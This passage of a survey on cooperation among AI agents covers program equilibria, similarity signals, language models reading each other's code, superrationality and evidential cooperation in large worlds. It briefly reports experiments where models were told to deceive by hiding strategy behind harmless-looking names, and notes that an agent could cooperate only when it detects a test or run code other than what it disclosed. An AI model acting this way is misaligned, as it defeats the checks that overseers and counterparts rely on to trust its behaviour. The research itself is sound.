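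Barasz and colleagues call FairBot's cooperation robust, meaning that it does not require the two programs to have the same source code. Two FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate, and they can use different systems of axioms, within limits. The paper also calls FairBot unexploitable, meaning that no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates. FairBot cooperates only when it has proved that its opponent will cooperate, so this guarantee holds if the axioms of arithmetic prove only true statements.

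FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone, even though it would earn 3 instead of 2 by defecting. The paper's second program, PrudentBot, defects against them and earns the extra point. It cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot can't be exploited, and it cooperates with itself and with FairBot. The second proof needs an extra axiom stating that arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against a constant defector because there is no proof that the defector cooperates. Arithmetic can't prove that no such proof exists without assuming its own consistency, since an inconsistent system would prove everything.

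"Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" defends taking advantage of unconditional cooperators by arguing that a cold virus counts as one. It "could" mutate and put its host in hospital but doesn't, and nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting their friends. This seems right about viruses, but less so about a trusting agent that represents someone. Also, no program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent, because an opponent can reward or punish any feature of its code.

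The paper's answer to whether intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in one-off dilemmas is "In a word, no, not yet." The paper assumes that agents can exchange source code with perfect reliability, and the searches for proofs might take impossibly long.

Duclaux and colleagues examined how such programs would fare in competition. They used the helping game with exactly the payoffs used here, and eight programs that included the length-limited FairBot. Mutual refusal remained an equilibrium, but there were also equilibria in which both sides always helped, and FairBot had a part in every one of those. The authors then simulated populations in which more successful programs spread, and every population ended in full cooperation. (Two of the pairings depend on an unsolved question about the length of certain proofs. If the answer goes the other way, 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation.)

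### Seeing only how different the other agent is

Two strangers will rarely get to read each other's complete code. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) asked how much agents could achieve with far less information. In their model, each principal submits a policy. Each policy receives a single number that measures how different the two policies are, then chooses an action. The number might come from a mediator, or from knowing that the same code base produced both agents.

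In the paper's main example, each agent's policy sets a threshold, and the agent helps if the difference it observes is no greater than that threshold. This difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always help and each gets 2. Now suppose A's principal lowers A's threshold to 0.9 so that A refuses a little more often. A observes a difference of 0.1 plus noise and helps 80% of the time. B observes the same gap plus its own noise, so it helps only 90% of the time. A's expected payoff falls to 3 × 0.9 − 0.8 = 1.9. Lowering the threshold further reduces A's payoff further, and raising it above 1 also makes B help less. Setting both thresholds to 1 is therefore an equilibrium.

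The paper proves that a difference signal can support the same cooperative outcomes as full transparency. An outcome is individually rational if each player gets at least the payoff it could secure while the other player tries to minimize that payoff. In the helping game, this minimum is 0. For every individually rational outcome, some difference signal makes it an equilibrium. The proof uses a signal that is 0 if both principals submit the intended policies and 1 otherwise. The policies play their agreed parts if the signal is 0 and hold the other player to its minimum if the signal is 1.

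This result is weaker than it may sound, because the proof uses a signal chosen to fit the outcome. With the right signal, even a lopsided arrangement is an equilibrium. A second theorem covers more natural signals, which are lowest between copies, treat both sides alike and reveal little when the difference is high. In games like the helping game with these signals, if there is an equilibrium that no other outcome improves on for both players, that equilibrium gives both the same payoff.

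The paper also tests whether neural networks can learn to use such a signal. To make cooperation hard to learn, it defines cooperating as closely matching a complicated mathematical function. When two networks took turns improving against each other from a random start, none of 26 runs led to cooperation. In another 28 runs, each network first practised cooperating with copies of itself and doing as well as it could against random opponents. Of these runs, 26 reached partial cooperation, and the average payoff was a little over halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation. The networks cooperated almost fully after the practice phase, but less as they went on training against each other. These are early results from one artificial game, and random opponents may be poor practice for meeting a trained but uncooperative one. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives language models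 a similar signal, a percentage stating how alike they are, and finds that it can lead them to cooperate.

Duclaux and colleagues varied how much their eight programs could learn about each other. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the partner's program that a signal removes, and had each program help only if it was confident enough that its partner was one it would help. When programs required 80% confidence, every equilibrium was mutual refusal at 47% transparency. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. When programs required 50% confidence, 14% transparency was enough, or 7% if the signal was based on the code's structure instead of its behaviour. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency. As in Gauthier's condition, cooperation here depends on reading others well enough, with a sharp threshold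 for how well.

### Language models as readers

Until recently, programs were poor at analysing unfamiliar code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which entrants could submit any program and each program received its opponent's source code. The top three finishers ignored that code and played randomly.

Language models are much better readers. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when comments and revealing names were removed, and 84% when every name was replaced with gibberish. If constrained maximisers could read strangers this well, with p at 0.88 and q at 0.12, the formula above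 would favour them once they made up about 8% of the population. Newer models probably read code better, but none of these strategies was written to fool a reader.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play each other, and told some of the copies to deceive when it helped them. One deceptive agent planned to use harmless-looking function names to hide a search through its opponent's likely replies. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. When the researchers simulated competition in the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and of deceptive agents were both stable. In a game of collecting coins on a grid, agents told only to maximise their score replaced both. Each match lasted many rounds, and the agents could revise their programs between matches. After the first match, the programs relied less on reading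 code and more on the history of play, so some of the cooperation probably came from repeated play.

Glass replaces code with short documents in plain English, one for each player's strategy. A language model (Claude Opus 4.6 in the main tournament) reads both documents and decides whether the first player splits a sum equally or takes all of it. Of nine strategies, the best was to share with exactly those who would share with you. Always sharing came eighth and always taking came last. When two copies of the winning strategy meet, each one's choice depends on the other's, as with two FairBots. Sharing and taking are both consistent, and the model chose sharing without using a theorem.

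A reader that relies on judgement instead of proof can be wrong. In Glass's game, the gain from receiving one share about equalled the loss from giving five, so an agent lost about five times as much when others misread its document as when it misread theirs. Conditional sharing therefore also requires less sacrifice than conditional helping does in the helping game. One of the nine strategies treated every partner as that partner would treat someone who always shares, so it would not cooperate with a strategy like PrudentBot, which takes from the generous.

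### Large networks and undisclosed changes

Most capable AI systems are neural networks with billions of parameters, which nobody can read like a short program. Oesterheld and colleagues add that under full transparency, at least one network must take as input another network at least as large as itself, but most successful models are far larger than their inputs. One response is to have the network write a short, readable program or document that then makes the decision. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) does this, using language models as approximate interpreters of each other's policy code.

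Another reply is that agents can inspect each other without symbols or proofs. In *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026), each agent has an adjustable number, and its chance of helping depends on its own number plus γ times its partner's. Each agent adjusts its number to raise its own payoff. If an agent helps slightly more often, it loses 1 for each unit of extra help but gains 3γ, because its partner helps more in response. Agents that start with roughly even odds of helping therefore move towards cooperation as they learn if γ is above 1/3, which is also the chance of another round that repetition requires. The result extends to a class of small neural networks. But when the networks also had to learn how strongly to respond to each other, those that started with no response often failed to learn to cooperate. Networks that can read each other may therefore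 still fail to cooperate if nothing in their training teaches them to use what they read.

A more serious objection is that the code an agent discloses may not be the code that runs. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each side can change what its program does without changing what the other side sees, the only stable outcomes are the equilibria of the original game, so inspection adds nothing. In the helping game, cooperation fails even if only one side can do this, because that side will refuse to help and the other then has no reason to help. Testing an agent's behaviour does not solve the problem, because an agent that can tell a test from a real encounter can cooperate in the test and refuse in the real encounter.

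Special hardware can certify which program a machine is running, and a trusted third party could run both programs itself. Either would restore the link between the program an agent shows and what the agent does. But the agents must trust the hardware's manufacturer or the third party, and make sure that the certified program controls the decision and that its owner can't override it. This requires less than a contract does, because nobody has to punish anyone afterwards, but it is still hard to arrange between societies with no supplier or institution in common.

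### Secrets and bad bargains

Inspection can also reveal too much. An agent that buys for its principal may store the highest price the principal will pay, and a seller that can read the agent will charge exactly that. Attackers can also use the code to find an agent's weaknesses. Principals could disclose less, for instance by letting a mediator compute a difference score or using cryptographic methods that prove a fact about a program without revealing the program. Todorov and colleagues suggest studying certified properties instead of full disclosure. An agent's tendency to help those who help it is much less sensitive than its price limit, but it may be much harder to prove for a large network.

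Finally, transparency makes bad equilibria possible along with good ones. Suppose B's principal submits a program that helps 40% of the time if A always helps, and otherwise never helps. If A always helps, it expects 3 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.2 and B expects 3 − 0.4 = 2.6. A would get nothing by refusing, so its best reply is to always help. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that in other games, full transparency allows equilibria that are worse for everyone than those of the original game.

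Their theorem about equal payoffs is a partial answer, since natural difference signals favour even-handed outcomes in symmetric games, but most real encounters are not symmetric. The simulations by Duclaux and colleagues are encouraging, but none of their eight programs made demands like B's. Two agents may also disagree about which of several good outcomes is fair. Barasz and colleagues note that programs like FairBot turn such games into bargaining problems but don't solve those problems.

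Agents that can never be in contact can't inspect each other in any of these ways.

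## Third view: cooperate with agents that decide as you do

Inspection gives A a reason to help because changing A's program changes what B does. Under the third view, A can have a reason to help even if it has no influence on B. If B faces the same choice and decides the same way, A can expect B to do whatever A does.

### Hofstadter's argument and his twenty friends

The AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, compares a one-off prisoner's dilemma to a problem in arithmetic. A girl in New Hampshire and a boy in California who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither affects the other. If reasoning alone can settle whether to cooperate, everyone who reasons correctly must reach the same answer, so either all rational players cooperate or all defect. Each does better if all cooperate, and a rational player who sees this will cooperate. In the helping game,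 each player gets 2 if all cooperate and 0 if all defect.

Hofstadter thinks this holds even if the other players' answers are already sealed in envelopes. Suppose the envelopes hold other pupils' answers to the division, and the girl notices that she has written 49 by mistake. Once she corrects it to 39, she expects to find 39 in the envelopes too, although their contents haven't changed. Since the players need no contact, the argument could apply even to agents that can never reach each other.

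Hofstadter calls players superrational if they reason this way, assume the others do too, and assume the others make the same assumption about everyone. Superrational players follow the same rule but don't always take the same action. He imagines a rich man offering $1 billion to one of twenty people, to be paid only if exactly one of them claims it. The best rule for all of them is to each roll a twenty-sided die and claim the money only if it lands on a particular number. This gives each person nearly a 2% chance of winning.

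In 1983 Hofstadter tested his argument by writing to twenty friends. He asked each to telephone him with a single choice, to cooperate or defect, which would apply in that friend's pairings with all nineteen others. If both friends in a pair cooperated, they would get $3 each, and if both defected, $1 each. If only one defected, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each person would get $57 in total if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. Hofstadter told his friends to consult nobody and to care only about their own winnings, and he described them all as about equally bright.

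Fourteen defected and received $43 each, while the six cooperators received $15. None of the cooperators whose reasons Hofstadter reports used his argument. One flipped a coin, one said he would feel better about a smaller sum earned by cooperating, and one didn't want to appear in print as a defector.

Scott Buresh, who defected, came closer to the argument. He wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, took himself to be typical, and predicted that a third of the group would cooperate. He calculated that defecting against such a group would pay him about three times as much as cooperating. Hofstadter replies that the others could do this calculation too, so Buresh should have expected them to defect as well.

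The result shows that bright people who know they are in the same position may not reason alike. It doesn't refute the argument, which is about players who all accept it. It also can't show how strongly one friend's choice was evidence about the others' choices. To measure that, Hofstadter would have needed many groups, to see whether people who cooperated tended to be in groups where others did too.

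### How much evidence is enough

Evidential decision theory doesn't need perfect agreement. Let h be the chance that B helps if A helps, and k the chance that B helps if A refuses. Helping is worth 3h − 1 to A and refusing is worth 3k, so A should help when

h − k > 1/3.

For any benefit b and cost c, the gap must exceed c/b. Repetition has the same threshold, because in both cases A gives up 1 to raise its chance of receiving 3.

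| Stranger | h | k | Value of helping | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy of A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Weakly similar, usually refuses | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Unrelated, usually helps | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Unrelated, hardly ever helps | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.94 | 0.06 |

A should decide by how much its choice changes the odds that the stranger helps, whatever those odds are to begin with. So A should help the weakly similar stranger, who will probably refuse, but not the unrelated one, who will probably help.

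A high rate of agreement between two agents can therefore be misleading. If A also helps only 2% of the time, it will make the same choice as the stranger in the last row 96% of the time, yet A can infer nothing about the stranger's choice from its own. Even if B is equally likely to match A whether A helps or refuses, the match rate has to be above two thirds. At 60%, h is 0.6 and k is 0.4, a gap of only 0.2.

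### The case for refusing even a copy

Several of Hofstadter's friends gave the causal decision theorist's objection. Sidney Nagel said that his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's, so he might as well treat the others' choices as fixed and defect, since that paid more. If any one of the six cooperators had defected and no one else had changed their answer, that person would have received $39 instead of $15.

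The objection is hard to answer. Suppose a friend of A's can see B's sealed choice and wants A to do well. If B has chosen to help, the friend hopes that A refuses, because A will then get 3 instead of 2. The friend hopes for the same if B has chosen to refuse. A knows that a better-informed friend would advise refusing in either case, so it seems perverse for A to help.

Causal theorists add that evidential reasoning confuses signs with causes. In a standard example, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer. People who enjoy smoking gain nothing by quitting, since they would still have the gene. Yet smoking is a sign of having the gene, so the evidential rule seems to imply that they should quit. Helping B because it is a good sign about B looks like the same mistake.

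They also answer the point that copies who help end up with 2 and copies who refuse end up with 0. An agent whose copy helps starts out better off, because its partner is going to give it 3. It gets 2 instead of 3 only because it needlessly gives up 1 by helping.

Evidential theorists reply that dominance reasoning is safe only when the chances of B's choices are the same whatever A does. Everyone accepts this when A's act influences B. For example, a student can't argue that she might as well skip the work because she will either pass or fail. Evidential theorists think A should count any dependence it knows about, whatever produces it, if it wants to know how well it will do.

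They reply to the smoking example that the gene works by producing a desire to smoke, which a smoker can notice. Once she knows she has the desire, she learns nothing more about her genes by going on to smoke, so the evidential rule allows it. When B is an exact copy of A, A has no such early sign of B's choice. That choice depends on the conclusion of the reasoning they share, which A doesn't know until it has finished reasoning.

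This reply seems right, but it also means the view applies to fewer cases. Strangers may share A's first inclinations without sharing the rest of its reasoning. A can then use its own inclinations to predict theirs, as Buresh did, and its final choice may add very little to that prediction.

Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, treats an agent's way of deciding as a mathematical function that takes in a situation and returns an act. If B runs the same function on the same situation as A, their choices are one result that appears in two places, as when two calculators divide 507 by 13. A should therefore choose the result that would be best if it appeared everywhere the function runs. That result is to help, since A then gets 2 instead of 0. The function doesn't determine who has the cancer gene, so a functional decision theorist treats the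 gene as fixed and smokes.

Functional and evidential decision theory can recommend different actions when two strangers are only partly alike. Suppose A's and B's choices tend to match because they learned from similar data, but they use different procedures to choose. Under evidential decision theory, A should help if its choice is still strong enough evidence about B's once A has accounted for its own inclinations. Under functional decision theory, A should refuse, because its function doesn't produce B's choice.

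It is unclear how to apply functional decision theory when programs differ. Philosophers have not agreed on a test for when two programs compute the same function, or on what would be true if a function returned a different output. The second question is a bit like asking what would follow if 507 divided by 13 were 49 instead of 39. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) leave the theory aside in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, partly because it is hard to formalise for agents that act over many steps.

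A developer releasing many copies of one agent can avoid some of this dispute, because the choice of program causes what every copy does. Causal reasoning therefore also favours a program that helps its copies. But a customer who could secretly alter a single copy would still gain by making it refuse to help the others.

### From unrelated strangers to exact copies

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* proposes an equilibrium concept that covers every degree of similarity. It applies to symmetric games, in which all players have the same options and payoffs. Suppose that everyone follows a strategy s, and one player considers switching to s′. Each other player has some probability b of making the same switch, and otherwise stays with s. If no switch pays on this assumption, for any player, then s is a similarity equilibrium. For two players, write u(x, y) for the payoff of playing x against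 y. The condition is that, for every s′,

u(s, s) ≥ b × u(s′, s′) + (1 − b) × u(s′, s).

When b is 0, nobody else switches, as in the usual definition of a Nash equilibrium. When b is 1, everyone switches together, so the only equilibria are the strategies that give the highest payoff when everyone follows them.

In the helping game, suppose both agents refuse and A considers helping. A would lose 1 and receive 3 with probability b, so switching is worthwhile if 3b − 1 is above 0. Now suppose both help and A considers refusing. B would still help with probability 1 − b, so A would get 3(1 − b) on average instead of 2. Both comparisons have the same threshold, b = 1/3. The only equilibrium is for both to help when b is above 1/3 and for both to refuse when it is below. This matches the evidential threshold because b equals the gap h − k in both cases.

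The paper also bounds how bad an equilibrium can be. Let R be the difference between a player's highest and lowest possible payoffs. With n players who are all similar to degree b, each gets at most R(1 − bⁿ⁻¹) less in equilibrium than it would if everyone followed the best common strategy. In the helping game R is 4, so the bound guarantees each agent at least 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 at b = 0.9, but only 0 at b = 0.5. In both cases the agents help each other and get 2. The bound is more useful in games whose equilibria are harder to work out.

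Cooperation can require more similarity as the number of players grows. Helping in the two-player game is equivalent to putting 4 into a pool that grows by half and is then split equally. A gets back 3 of the 6, for a net loss of 1, and B gets the other 3. With three players, each receives only 2 of the 6, so a contributor loses 2 and the other two gain 2 each. Contributing then pays only if b is above 1/2. For n players the threshold is

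(2n − 3) / (3(n − 1)),

which is 0.63 for ten players and approaches 2/3 as the group grows. The threshold rises because the contributor gets back less of its own contribution. If each agent instead played a separate helping game with every other agent, as in Hofstadter's experiment, the threshold would stay at 1/3.

Larger groups have much more trouble cooperating if a single exception spoils everything. Hofstadter describes a game, invented by his friend Bob Wolf, in which twenty people each have a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Hofstadter worried about "reverberant doubt", in which a player who wavers slightly realises that the others are probably wavering too and so wavers more. Quick thinkers may reach the end of this chain first. By the similarity condition, if everyone plans to push,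 holding back pays only if b¹⁹ is above 1/10, so b has to be above about 89%.

Similarity can also help with equilibrium selection. In the stag hunt described earlier, if both hunters plan to hunt hare, each expects 3 from hunting hare and 4b from switching to stag. Switching is therefore better when b is above 3/4, and hunting stag is then the only similarity equilibrium.

Some games have no similarity equilibrium at intermediate values of b. The paper gives an example with two sellers, who each choose a price from 2 to 5. If they choose the same price, each earns that price. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns its own price plus 2, and the more expensive seller earns the cheaper price minus 2. When b is 0.45, a seller charging 2 expects to gain by raising its price to 5, because the other may well do the same. But a seller charging 5 expects to gain by undercutting to 4, because the other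 may well stay at 5. A seller charging any price in between also expects to gain by changing it.

None of this would persuade a causal decision theorist. The paper mainly uses the concept to describe how language models respond to information about similarity, and leaves open whether ideal agents should reason this way.

### Choosing what everyone should choose

The upper limit, where b is 1, resembles the economist John Roemer's Kantian equilibrium, in which agents ask how they would like everyone to act. In a symmetric game, the simplest version of Kantian equilibrium and the similarity equilibrium at b = 1 both select the strategy that is best when everyone follows it.

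Roemer's fuller version also covers people in different positions. Suppose two boats share a fishery, one going out for ten hours a day and the other for five. Their hours are a Kantian equilibrium if neither crew would want both boats to change their hours by the same percentage. Samoylenko, in *Kantian Equilibrium in the Age of Multi-Agent Systems*, argues that work on AI agents has focused too much on Nash-like behaviour, and that this matters especially where agents share a resource.

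Under both ideas, exact copies should help each other, but for different reasons. A superrational agent helps because it predicts that the other will do the same. A Kantian agent doesn't need a prediction, because it thinks the right question is "what if everyone did this?" So it would help even a stranger who was certain to refuse, and lose 1 each time. Martin Gardner, one of Hofstadter's friends, felt this difference. He defected, thinking that the Kantian rule favoured cooperating but that to maximise his money he should defect and expect others to do the same.

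### Agents that have to predict themselves

So far b has been a given number. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues show how an agent could work out a similar quantity for itself. A standard Bayesian agent starts with several hypotheses about its surroundings and updates their probabilities as it observes more. It treats its own way of choosing as outside the world it is learning about. An embedded Bayesian agent has hypotheses about whole universes that include itself. Each hypothesis describes both how the agent will act and what it will observe, so the agent is uncertain about its own future acts and can learn from them.

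Suppose A gives probability α to the hypothesis that B follows the same policy as A does, and 1 − α to the hypothesis that B's policy is unrelated. A hasn't finished planning, and thinks that it and an unrelated B are each 50% likely to help. If A helps, B is certain to help under the first hypothesis and 50% likely to under the second. If A refuses, B is certain to refuse under the first and still 50% likely to help under the second. The gap between h and k is therefore α, and A should help if α is above 1/3. (The result is the same for any starting chance of helping between 0 and 1.)

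In each of these possible universes, A's current act has no effect on B's. The two acts are linked only because A doesn't know which universe it is in, and its own act is a clue. Meulemans and colleagues call this dependence informational rather than causal. They choose the evidential rule for their agents because it opens new routes to cooperation and fits the way current AI models make predictions.

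If such agents meet repeatedly, they can discover that they are alike. The paper describes two identical agents that care only about the current round and don't know they are identical. They may start by defecting. But each time they make the same choice, they have more reason to think they follow the same policy, and after enough matching defections they may both switch to cooperating. With the payoffs of the helping game and α at 10%, A switches once it thinks an unrelated policy would have had less than about a 22% chance of refusing every time so far. If A thinks that policies that always refuse are common enough, it never switches.

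In a one-off encounter, A has no record to learn from, so its choice depends on how high α is at the start. Meulemans and colleagues argue that α should start high because simpler universes deserve more initial weight, and a universe with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. This argument seems like a weak guide to a particular stranger, who may come from another developer and show obvious signs of being different. If A is wrong about the stranger, it also has no later rounds in which to correct the mistake.

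The paper then defines an embedded equilibrium. All agents share a probability distribution over the ways their policies might be connected, and use it to judge acts they would otherwise never take. They are in equilibrium if none expects to gain by changing its policy, given what such a change would indicate about the others. In a Nash equilibrium, each agent instead treats the others' policies as fixed.

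Suppose the distribution includes only universes in which A and B act alike. If both help, A expects that if it refused, B would refuse too, and A would get 0 instead of 2. Mutual help is then an embedded equilibrium, though it is never a Nash equilibrium of the helping game. If the two policies are unconnected under the distribution, the embedded equilibria are the same as the Nash equilibria.

The result therefore depends mostly on the assumed connections, and agents may be wrong about them. Suppose two agents always help each other, and each believes that if it refused, the other would too. Since neither ever refuses, they never see whether this is true. The paper also defines a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent relies on its own beliefs. It proves that, in its most general setting, any set of deterministic policies can be such an equilibrium if the agents have suitable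 beliefs about actions they never take. Knowing that an outcome is a subjective embedded equilibrium is thus of little use without separate evidence for those beliefs.

In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) apply the theory to agents built on foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models). They report that these agents reached stable cooperation in simple dilemmas when the agents planned ahead.

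### Which strangers the argument leaves out

Under this argument, A has no reason to help a stranger whose choice is too weakly connected to its own. If A can't tell similar strangers from others, it has to average over everyone it might meet. For A to have a reason to help, near-copies with a gap of 0.8 would then have to make up at least 42% of the strangers it meets, assuming the rest are unrelated to it.

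Two agents with the same abilities or training may still make decisions differently. If B is a causal decision theorist, it will refuse to help however similar it believes A to be, so A's decision to help on evidential grounds gives A no reason to expect help from B. People may also be a poor match for an AI agent, even if both are intelligent and well-meaning, because they can reach their decisions in very different ways.

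A buyer and a seller face different choices, so it is unclear what it would mean for one to do the same as the other. They could follow a common rule that specifies an action for each role, as with the twenty-sided die, but they would first have to find the same rule. The similarity equilibrium covers only symmetric games and doesn't specify how they should find it.

The argument also doesn't cover strangers who would help A no matter what A did. Refusing to help them gives A a payoff of 3 instead of 2, so an agent that cares only about its own payoff will take their help and give nothing back. A Kantian agent would help them, but it would also help agents that always refuse.

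## Cooperation with agents that can never be contacted

Reasoning from similarity works at any distance because neither agent has to send or receive anything. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) applies it to civilisations too far apart to ever exchange a signal. The paper argues that people who care what happens in those civilisations should act partly on their inhabitants' values, because this makes it more likely that some of the inhabitants act on human values too. Researchers now call this idea evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

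### The argument and its premises

ECL depends on the universe being very large. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) gives the usual grounds for believing that it is. He notes that if space is flat or open, is much the same everywhere, and does not loop back on itself, then it is infinite and contains infinitely many civilisations. Some theories of the early universe and of quantum physics add further universes. Nobody has confirmed any of this, but many physicists take it seriously.

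This kind of cooperation requires that, among so many civilisations, some agents reason about decisions much as people do but want different things, because agents with the same values would have nothing to exchange. Such agents plausibly exist if values and styles of reasoning vary independently. This seems at least partly true of people, who can agree about decision theory and still disagree about what matters.

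Both sides must also care about what happens far away, because each can act only in its own region. A can benefit B only if B cares about what happens in A's region. Someone who values happiness will usually value it wherever it occurs. But a civilisation that wants only a pleasant home planet gains nothing from help given elsewhere, so it has no reason to cooperate.

Finally, A must treat its choice as evidence about what similar agents choose, as evidential decision theory recommends. Causal decision theorists object, as they do about copies, that A's choice has no effect elsewhere.

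If these premises hold, A's decision to give weight to other agents' values is evidence that similar agents are giving weight to A's. They all do better if everyone does this than if no one does. Oesterheld concludes that, to get the full benefit, all the cooperators should maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions, each of which measures how good an outcome is by one agent's values.

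Suppose A wants as much music in the universe as possible, B wants as much wilderness as possible, and each has a spare planet. A's planet can produce either 1 unit of music or 3 of wilderness, and B's can produce either 1 unit of wilderness or 3 of music. If each pursues its own value, A gets 1 unit of music and B gets 1 unit of wilderness. If each pursues the other's value, both get 3. Whatever B does, A gets 1 more unit by producing music itself, so this is the helping game with 1 added to every payoff. A should therefore produce wilderness if doing so raises the probability that B produces music by more than 1/3.

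Afterwards, A will see a planet covered in forest that it doesn't particularly want, and it will have only its own reasoning for believing that there is probably more music somewhere else.

With many civilisations, A must also consider those that share its love of music. If A grows forests, the music-lovers that reason like A will probably do so too, and each will then produce 1 unit less of the music A wants. Suppose there are a million other music-lovers and a million wilderness-lovers, and A's decision to help raises each one's chance of helping by 0.1 percentage points. A can then expect 1,000 music-lovers to switch to forests and 1,000 wilderness-lovers to switch to music. It gains 3,000 units of music from the wilderness-lovers, loses 1,000 from the other music-lovers and gives up 1 of its own, for an expected net gain of 1,999 units.

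So the link to any single distant mind can be tiny, because there are so many of them. The link to agents with different values only has to be strong enough relative to the link to agents with the same values, which in this example means more than about a third as strong. If A's decision shifted the wilderness-lovers by only 0.02 points, A would expect 600 − 1,000 − 1, a loss of 401.

### Settling on a compromise without talking

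Most real choices are less simple than forests or music, and there are many ways to share the gains. Agents that can't negotiate must each pick a compromise and hope the others have picked the same one. To study this problem, Treutlein (2023) built the first game-theoretic model of ECL in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*. He treats it as a bargaining problem, with a set of outcomes the agents could reach together and a disagreement point, which is what they get without a compromise.

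In his opening example, Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5, in separate places. Each can spend resources on their own values or the other's. Alice's utility equals the total they both spend on her values. For Bob's values, x units spent in one place produce √(2x) units of utility. Returns diminish separately in each place, so Bob would rather have a little spent in both than a lot in one.

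| | Alice spends on Bob's values | Bob spends on Alice's values | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 1.85 | 3.15 | 11.30 | 3.85 |

The second row shows the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the product of the agents' gains over the disagreement point. Here the gains are about 1.30 and 0.69. Alice and Bob each spend 1.85 units on Bob's values. If one of them spent more than the other, they could shift some spending between the two places and both be better off. Treutlein proves a general version of this for agents whose utility is a sum of what happens in each place. When the options vary smoothly, everyone must maximise the same weighted sum, as Oesterheld proposed, to reach an outcome that can't be improved for one agent without hurting another.

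Oesterheld and Treutlein disagree about how to choose the weights. Oesterheld suggested scaling the utility functions so that they all vary by the same amount. Treutlein gives an example in which this takes two agents from payoffs of 0 and 0 to payoffs of −1 and 3. The first agent would do better to ignore the compromise, and will do so if it can work this out. The Nash bargaining solution can't have this defect because it considers only outcomes that leave no agent worse off than at the disagreement point.

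Treutlein also thinks the Nash solution is a likely focal outcome, meaning one that separate agents would find without talking. A few simple principles single it out, including that removing options nobody would have chosen shouldn't change the result. In a standard model of haggling, where two sides take turns making offers, the outcome also approaches the Nash solution as the risk of talks breaking down at each step approaches zero. These two derivations make it more likely that distant thinkers have found it too. But economists have also derived rival solutions from other principles, and strangers who follow conflicting bargaining rules may fail to cooperate even when they can meet.

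### How the gains shrink

Alice and Bob each know that the other exists and what the other wants. To drop this assumption, Treutlein gives each civilisation a type, which covers its values and its situation, and a belief about how common the other types are. Suppose two types have equal resources, and spending on either type's values has square-root returns, so that four times the spending achieves twice as much. Each type may think it is the more common one, since its own existence is some evidence of that. The Nash bargaining solution for this case gives the following results.

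| Belief that a distant civilisation is of the other type | Share of resources each gives to the other type's values | Gain over no compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

If A thinks the other type is rarer, its gains fall much more than proportionally. It expects help from fewer civilisations, and it expects each of them to give less because they think A's type is rare. The researcher Stuart Armstrong had earlier called this a "double decrease". The drop is gentler if returns diminish faster, as when utility grows with the logarithm of spending, because a small contribution to a neglected value then achieves more.

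If every civilisation simply does what is best by its own values in its own region, that is the only Nash equilibrium of the model, apart from ties. Treutlein therefore uses a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, the dependency equilibrium. Like the embedded equilibrium described earlier, it requires that no agent expects to gain by acting differently, given what doing so would indicate about the others. (For acts that nobody is expected to take, the definition assigns them a small probability and lets it shrink towards zero.)

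For example, suppose each agent can produce either 3 units for its own type and nothing for the other, or 2 units for both types. The two types are equally common, and every agent expects all the others to choose as it does. With one other agent, each expects 2 + 2 = 4 units if both cooperate and 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 if both act selfishly, since the other agent is of the same type half the time. With ten others, each expects 2 + 20 = 22 units if all cooperate and 3 + 15 = 18 if all act selfishly. When all cooperate, each agent produces 1 unit less for its own type but expects to receive 0.5 more from every other agent. So cooperation is better for each agent when there are more than two others, and universal cooperation is then a dependency equilibrium.

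Treutlein proves that any outcome that improves on a Nash equilibrium for some agents without hurting others is a dependency equilibrium. The Nash bargaining solution is one such outcome. The theorem is reassuring, but it leaves many outcomes possible. As with subjective embedded equilibria, almost any mutually beneficial arrangement is stable if the agents have suitable beliefs about one another.

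### When a subgroup does better alone

A compromise that includes everybody can also leave some members worse off than a smaller one would. Suppose A and B can each give up to 1 point, and whoever they help gets three times as much. C wants help but has nothing to give. If A and B help only each other, each gains 2. Under the Nash bargaining solution for all three, A and B each give two ninths of their help to C and everyone gains 4/3, so A and B would both do better without C.

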